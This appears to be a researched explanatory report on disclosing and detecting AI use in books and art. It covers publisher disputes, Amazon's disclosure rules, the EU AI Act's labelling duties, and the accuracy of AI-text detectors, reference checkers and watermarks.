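Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, told its artists in December 2023 not to use generative AI in finished *Magic* products. The next month, it posted an advertisement showing cards against an old-fashioned laboratory background. Viewers noticed odd details in the background and accused the company of using AI. Wizards replied that humans had made the picture.

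A few days later the company admitted this was wrong. An outside supplier had made the picture, and some AI-generated parts had come in through ordinary design software such as Photoshop. By then the illustrator Dave Rapoza had said publicly that he would stop working for the company.

Wizards had vouched for a picture that a supplier made. The supplier knew, or could have found out, which tools were used for the background, so Wizards might have avoided the false denial by phoning the supplier before its first reply. The admission also shows that a false denial can be sincere, since a designer who paints most of a picture and fills a corner with one click of an AI tool may well say that a human made it.

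A more recent dispute arose from a studio's openness about AI. Swen Vincke, who runs the game studio Larian, told an interviewer that the studio had experimented with AI tools while developing its next *Divinity* game. PR Daily's *Larian CEO takes defensive approach in response to backlash over AI-use* reports that some fans took this to mean that AI could take artists' jobs or end up in the finished game. Players who hear "AI tools" may think of AI-generated character art. Vincke then had to explain that the game would contain no AI components.

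### Where communication failed

In all these disputes, someone lacked information that someone else had or might have had. The table shows where communication failed in five of them.

| Case | Who knew most | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *The Future of Truth* | Rosenbaum | He named the AI tools but not the passages they had touched |
| *Shy Girl* | By Ballard's account, the acquaintance who worked on the text | Readers complained for months before Hachette acted |
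| Falade's novel | Falade | He and his agents disagree about whether they asked him |
| *Wild Horse Country* | Mertens | Her agent asked and got an answer, but couldn't confirm it |
| The *Magic* advertisement | The supplier | Wizards denied AI use before it had the facts |

The two cases with agreed facts both ended in an admission. In Rosenbaum's case, the admission followed questions that could be answered in a library, and the misquoted people could also give evidence. In the authorship disputes, the accusers relied on the text, and the authors could offer only their word, supported at best by drafts that few people would ever read. A publisher that wants to avoid false content can pay someone to check quotations, but paying someone to check authorship would give it much less certainty.

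The people who looked hardest for signs of AI had the least access to evidence. The YouTube critic of *Shy Girl* had only the finished book. Agents and publishers could have asked for drafts, but they were under pressure to close a deal or reply to a newspaper. In Falade's and Mertens's cases, the author lost the deal while the facts were still in dispute. Such a loss can hurt a first-time novelist with only one book more than an agent, who can soon sell another.

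The withdrawals were still defensible, because an agent who keeps selling a manuscript while privately doubting its origin misleads the buyer. But agents could suspend a sale instead of ending it, and explain in the same letter what they know, what they don't and what the author says. O'Keefe's letter did much of this by reporting both the denial and the 11 drafts.

### Why the cases can't show how common this is

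The number of scandals depends on more than the number of books with hidden AI text:

scandals = books with hidden AI text × share that somebody notices × share of those that the press covers

Ten scandals could come from 1,000 such books if people noticed a tenth of them and the press covered a tenth of those. They could equally come from 20 books if people noticed every one and the press covered half. (This leaves out false accusations, which would add scandals without adding any AI books.)

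Cases that make a good news story also get more publicity. Fourteen publishers had bid for Falade's novel, and Rosenbaum had written a book about truth. A gardening guide with 26 bad quotations would probably not have made the front page. FutureParty cites figures from the data company Bowker of 642,000 traditionally published titles and 3.5 million self-published ones in a year. The famous cases are therefore a tiny and unusual sample of published books.

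Mistaken accusations are probably even less visible. ArtsJournal relays a report that filters at the book distributor Ingram wrongly marked a book as AI-generated. That mistake came to light, but an author rejected because of a detector score may never learn the reason.

The press does not hear about most honest disclosures either. The agent Emma Dries told the Wall Street Journal that she had recently turned down a nonfiction writer whose work excited her. The writer had admitted to using AI often, though only for inspiration. Other agents had already made offers, and Dries expects the writer to be published, perhaps without the AI use ever coming up again.

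## Evidence on disclosure, detection and checking

In several of these disputes, an agent had already asked about AI, a contract had banned it, or a publisher had run a detector. Researchers have measured the error rates of detectors, reference checkers and watermarks, but there is much less evidence on disclosure rules, contracts and certificates.

### Telling Amazon

Since September 2023, Amazon has required self-publishing authors to report AI-generated content. Its *Content Guidelines* don't require a novelist to report getting a plot from a chatbot if the novelist writes the sentences. The rule therefore doesn't cover AI-generated ideas, though the clients surveyed by Hwang and colleagues considered generating ideas a major use of AI.

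The Authors Guild's *Amazon's New Disclosure Policy for AI-Generated Book Content* reports that the guild had also asked for labels on book listings but Amazon hadn't agreed. A trade article in November 2026 claimed that Amazon had since tightened its AI rules. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared Amazon's current rules page with 94 archived copies and found the same wording in all 95.

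Reporting AI use doesn't stop a book from being sold on Amazon. A company spokesperson told Rogelberg (2026, *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*) that Amazon removes books that break its guidelines, whether or not AI made them. Outsiders can't tell how many authors report their AI use truthfully, because the answers are private. Amazon could roughly estimate this by running a detector on a random sample of books whose authors said they hadn't used AI.

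Amazon also limits how many books an author can upload. Publishers Weekly reported a limit of three new titles a day in 2023, and a limit of ten titles followed in 2025. Since September 21, 2026, the limit has been two new titles per format per week, according to *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026). That reduces the maximum for one account from 1,095 ebooks a year under the first limit to 104, which is fewer than the 200-plus novels the romance writer reportedly released in a year.

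An upload limit works without anyone having to prove how a book was made, but it also slows down a human author with a long list of older books to publish. It may not reduce the total much, because about 30,000 accounts uploading at the new maximum could match the 3.08 million ebooks that came out in 2025. The sales studies end before the limit changed, so they can't show its effect.

The ebook shop Kobo is stricter. Holloway reports that it rejects 45 percent of the titles people try to upload, though it isn't clear how many of the rejected titles had human authors.

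### Why honest writers keep quiet

Admitting to AI use lowers trust, so even honest writers have a reason to say nothing. "I used AI" can mean a grammar check or a whole generated novel, and readers may assume the latter.

Suppose an agent receives 100 manuscripts. Sixty of the writers used no AI, 30 used it to correct their grammar, and 10 generated their text. The agent asks everyone "Did you use AI?" and rejects those who say yes. The 30 say yes and the 10 lie. The agent has now turned away 30 manuscripts that were probably acceptable, and the share of generated manuscripts among the rest has risen from 10 percent to

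10 / 70 ≈ 14 percent

Once word gets around, the 30 will start saying no as well, and may tell themselves that a grammar check doesn't count.

The agent would do better to ask whether AI wrote any sentences in the manuscript, and to say beforehand which uses are acceptable. The 30 could then truthfully answer no. The other 10 could still lie, but they couldn't later claim they had misunderstood the question.

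Contracts can make disclosure of AI use binding. The Authors Guild's model clauses ask authors to disclose AI-generated text, and publishers to get the author's consent before using AI for covers, translations or audiobook narration. Austrian publishers rejected an "AI-free" sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires disclosure, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026).

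A contract gives a publisher grounds to act on a breach, but someone still has to discover it. Entangled Text reports that comments by two artists on Instagram drew attention to the cover that Tor later withdrew.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes two duties that affect text and art. The first requires companies that provide generative AI systems to put a machine-readable mark in the output to identify it as AI-generated. This duty began on August 2, 2026 for new systems and on December 2 for those already on the market. The amending law that settled the details was published only on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

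Second, since August 2, organizations and professionals who use AI must clearly label deepfakes and AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or scientific developments under debate. Deepfakes are generated or altered pictures, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. People must be able to see or hear the label, so the machine-readable mark isn't enough. Breaking either rule can cost up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

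The law doesn't require a label on most AI books. A novel isn't normally published to inform the public, and a picture of a dragon wouldn't be mistaken for a photograph. A popular psychology book might need a label, but the law exempts text that has had human review or editorial control if somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The review has to cover the substance, not just spelling and grammar. The editor in the dissonance example read only for style, so that review probably wouldn't count.

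The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that a publisher loses the exemption if AI materially changes the text after the editor has approved it. This would apply if a chatbot tightened a chapter and reworded its quotations after someone had checked them.

The exemption makes sense as a measure against misinformation because checked text is more likely to be accurate, but it doesn't help readers who want to know who wrote the text.

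A voluntary code explains how to comply with the EU AI Act's content-marking rules. The European Commission listed 266 signatories on November 18, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Midjourney or any of the Big Five publishers. Enforcement has barely started. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), Poland opened the first fully formed national enforcement office on October 28, and the EU is still drafting common technical standards for the marks.

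### How accurate detectors are

Early AI detectors performed badly. In 2023, Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools, and none reached 80 percent accuracy. The tools did much worse when someone had edited or paraphrased the AI text.

The same year, Weixin Liang, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors marked 61 percent of these essays as AI-generated, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors relied heavily on predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share wrongly flagged fell to about 12 percent.

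All seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed on about

91 × 0.61⁷ ≈ 3

A second detector's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because detectors can share a weakness.

Newer detectors are much better. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago found that Pangram had error rates close to zero on longer passages. Russell and colleagues got a similar result when they tested Pangram on opinion pieces. But newspaper columns are mostly by fluent writers, and these were written before ChatGPT, so that result may not apply to a first novel by someone who writes in a second language or uses a chatbot to correct the grammar. All of these tests also predate the AI models released in the fall of 2026.

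Better detectors can't fully solve the problem of text written partly by a person and partly by a chatbot, because they analyze only the final words, while most rules on AI use depend on how the text was produced. Amazon counts a chatbot's draft as AI-generated even after a writer thoroughly rewrites it, but a detector may pass the rewritten version. A writer's own draft that a chatbot has polished counts as AI-assisted under Amazon's rules, though a detector may flag it.

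### What a flag means

Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 manuscripts and has a detector that catches 95 percent of AI-written ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. If 100 of the manuscripts are AI-written, the detector flags 95 of them and 9 of the 900 human ones. The share of flagged writers who are innocent is

9 / (95 + 9) ≈ 9 percent

If only 10 manuscripts are AI-written, the detector flags on average 9.5 of them and 9.9 of the 990 human ones:

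9.9 / (9.5 + 9.9) ≈ 51 percent

An honest writer has a 1 percent risk of being wrongly flagged in both cases. But the chance that a flagged manuscript is AI-written is quite different in each, because it depends on how many of the manuscripts are AI-written, which the publisher doesn't know.

False-flag rates can also differ widely between groups even when the average is 1 percent. Suppose that 100 of the 900 honest writers in the first case write in a second language and have a 5 percent chance of being wrongly flagged, while the other 800 have a 0.5 percent chance. The detector would then wrongly flag five of the 100 second-language writers and four of the other 800.

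Book-length manuscripts raise another difficulty. If a detector splits a novel into 300 passages and wrongly flags one human passage in 1,000, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26 percent

assuming the mistakes are independent. An agent who hears that a detector "found AI" in a novel should therefore ask how many passages it flagged. One flagged passage in 300 is weak evidence, while 200 would be hard to explain as bad luck.

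These calculations support using a detector to choose which manuscripts to examine more closely. A publisher that rejects every flagged manuscript will reject some honest writers and may never find out which ones.

### Checking references

In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr tested five reference checkers, which are programs that look up details such as titles, authors and DOIs in research databases. The test used 104 references from three documents. The researchers had already checked the references by hand and found problems with 33 of them, including wrong authors, broken DOIs and works nobody could find.

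| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The tools that caught almost all the problem references also flagged about half of the good ones, while the tool with the fewest false alarms missed nearly half of the problem references. The test may have been unfair to HalRef, which is designed for PDFs in the ACL conference layout. The figures are also rough because 26 of the 33 problem references came from a single document.

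A typical paper has a much smaller share of bad references than these documents did. In a paper with 40 references, one of them false, RefChecker would probably catch the false one and also flag about

39 × 36/71 ≈ 20

good ones. The author would have to look up about 21 entries instead of 40. That is a useful saving for one author, but a conference with 5,000 such papers would have around 100,000 false alarms to sort through. Some of the errors come from reading references out of PDFs, so tools may do better if authors supply the reference list as a separate file.

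Like the audits, these tools can't tell whether a real source supports the claim it is cited for.

ACL has withdrawn acceptances over false references, and Badalova and Mayr cite a *Nature* report that researchers who use hallucinated references face a ban from arXiv. Given the false alarm rates in the table, someone has to confirm each case by hand before imposing such a penalty. Badalova and Mayr likewise recommend comparing the DOI, title, authors and place of publication before accepting a tool's result.

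Penalties for false references should make authors more careful, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do. Researchers could compare the rate of false references at a conference before and after it announced penalties, and also look at the rate at similar conferences that have no penalties.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI system adds to its output. As Sebastian Raschka explains, the software uses a secret key and the most recent tokens to score each candidate for the next token, and it favors candidates with good scores. The text reads normally, but anyone with the key can test whether it contains more well-scored tokens than chance would produce.

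In a simplified watermark, a key divides the possible tokens at each position into two halves, one of which is favored. In unmarked text, about half of the tokens come from the favored half by chance, or about 100 in a passage of 200. Suppose the watermark raises this to 65 percent, or 130. Unmarked text would reach 130 less than once in 50,000 passages, so the mark is easy to recognize. In a passage of 20 tokens, 65 percent is only 13 tokens, and unmarked text reaches that about 13 percent of the time. This is why short texts can't carry a reliable mark, and the EU code leaves out texts under 200 tokens, according to United Nations University.

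Editing weakens the mark. If a writer replaces half of the 200 tokens, the expected count falls to

0.65 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 115

which unmarked text reaches about once in 50 passages.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to watermarking all text from Claude models launched since August 2, 2026, wherever it offers them. *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* (Southern, 2026) reported that in August the company had not yet published the tools for reading the marks. Agents and editors can't use the watermarks until such tools are available outside the company.

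A watermark should rarely produce false positives on unaided human writing, because the writer would have to reproduce its pattern by accident. This is an advantage over detectors that look for a style, which people can share. But a watermark can show only that text passed through the model. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), a text that a person wrote may carry the watermark if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it. Translation is probably more likely to leave a watermark than proofreading or formatting, because the model chooses more of the words. A Portuguese novelist who translates a finished book with Claude could therefore have a watermarked manuscript.

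Labels can also misdescribe pictures made partly by AI and partly by hand. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) describes an artist who paints over a generated image by hand. Meta's image watermark can survive such changes, so a shop might label the finished work as AI-generated however much of it the artist painted. If the changes erase a watermark, software may treat the work as entirely human-made.

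People can also defeat watermarks deliberately. Germani and Spitale cite studies in which attackers removed up to 99 percent of the signal, and others in which attackers forged a mark on human work. Companies use incompatible systems, and some downloadable models have no watermark. A missing mark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote something. Watermarks work best against people who aren't trying to hide anything, or who generate text in bulk without editing it.

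### Certificates and drafts

Authors can certify that they wrote their own books. The Writers' Union of Canada has opened the "Human Authored" label to its almost 3,000 members, and Belgian publishers are considering a similar mark. The Canadian rules allow AI for research and outlining, so a certified novel could still follow a chatbot's outline.

The label relies on the author's word. Like polished prose, it is informative only if using it is harder or riskier for dishonest authors than for honest ones, for example because dishonest authors could lose the right to the label or be sued. Readers may also start to suspect authors who never apply for it, although some of those authors will not have heard of it.

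A writer's drafts, or a painting file with its layers intact, can show whether a work developed step by step. After the Tor case, Ilona Andrews, the author of the book, planned to request project files for all commissioned art. Asking for the file before paying is easier than reconstructing the work's history after readers complain.

Writers can also fake drafts by having a chatbot write a clumsy first version and then improve it repeatedly. A continuous record of someone typing is harder to fake but more intrusive, and writers who work on paper won't have one. Researchers could give editors a mixture of real and staged draft histories and count how many they classify correctly. Without such a test, it isn't clear how much weight editors should give to drafts.

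### When people read "AI" as "false"

Germani and Spitale object to visible labels mainly because people may take "AI-generated" to mean inaccurate or deceptive. If most readers checked labeled paragraphs and trusted unlabeled ones, they would doubt some correct AI text and miss errors in human-written text.

In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain in which labeling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate, even when the headline was true or a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling the headline false. People apparently assumed that AI had written the whole article without human help, so a more specific label might lower ratings less.

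Germani and Spitale propose disclosing AI use with a short account of what the AI did and who checked the result. They do this in their own paper, which they say they drafted and revised with AI. They cite *Hypnocracy* as a work that no simple label fits. The Italian writer Andrea Colamedici published it under the invented name Jianwei Xun, and it mixes his writing with passages from ChatGPT and Claude so thoroughly that he says nobody can tell who wrote what.

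Germani and Spitale's case is strong where readers want to know whether to believe a text, but weaker where they care who or what wrote it. They compare generative AI to a camera or a word processor but concede that those tools don't suggest content, a difference that matters to many buyers. *Hypnocracy* also misled readers about its author, which a plain label on the cover would have helped to prevent.

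For the psychology book, such an account might read: "A chatbot drafted parts of chapter 4, and the author checked every name and reference in it against the original source." An editor would then know which chapter to check first. But the statement depends on the writer's honesty, and Germani and Spitale accept that nobody can produce or review such accounts for billions of items. They still consider invisible watermarks useful for filtering bulk output from bots and spam operations. Their proposal for such accounts remains largely untested. Studies could test whether readers judge a text's accuracy better when they see a specific statement than when they see "AI-generated" or nothing at all.
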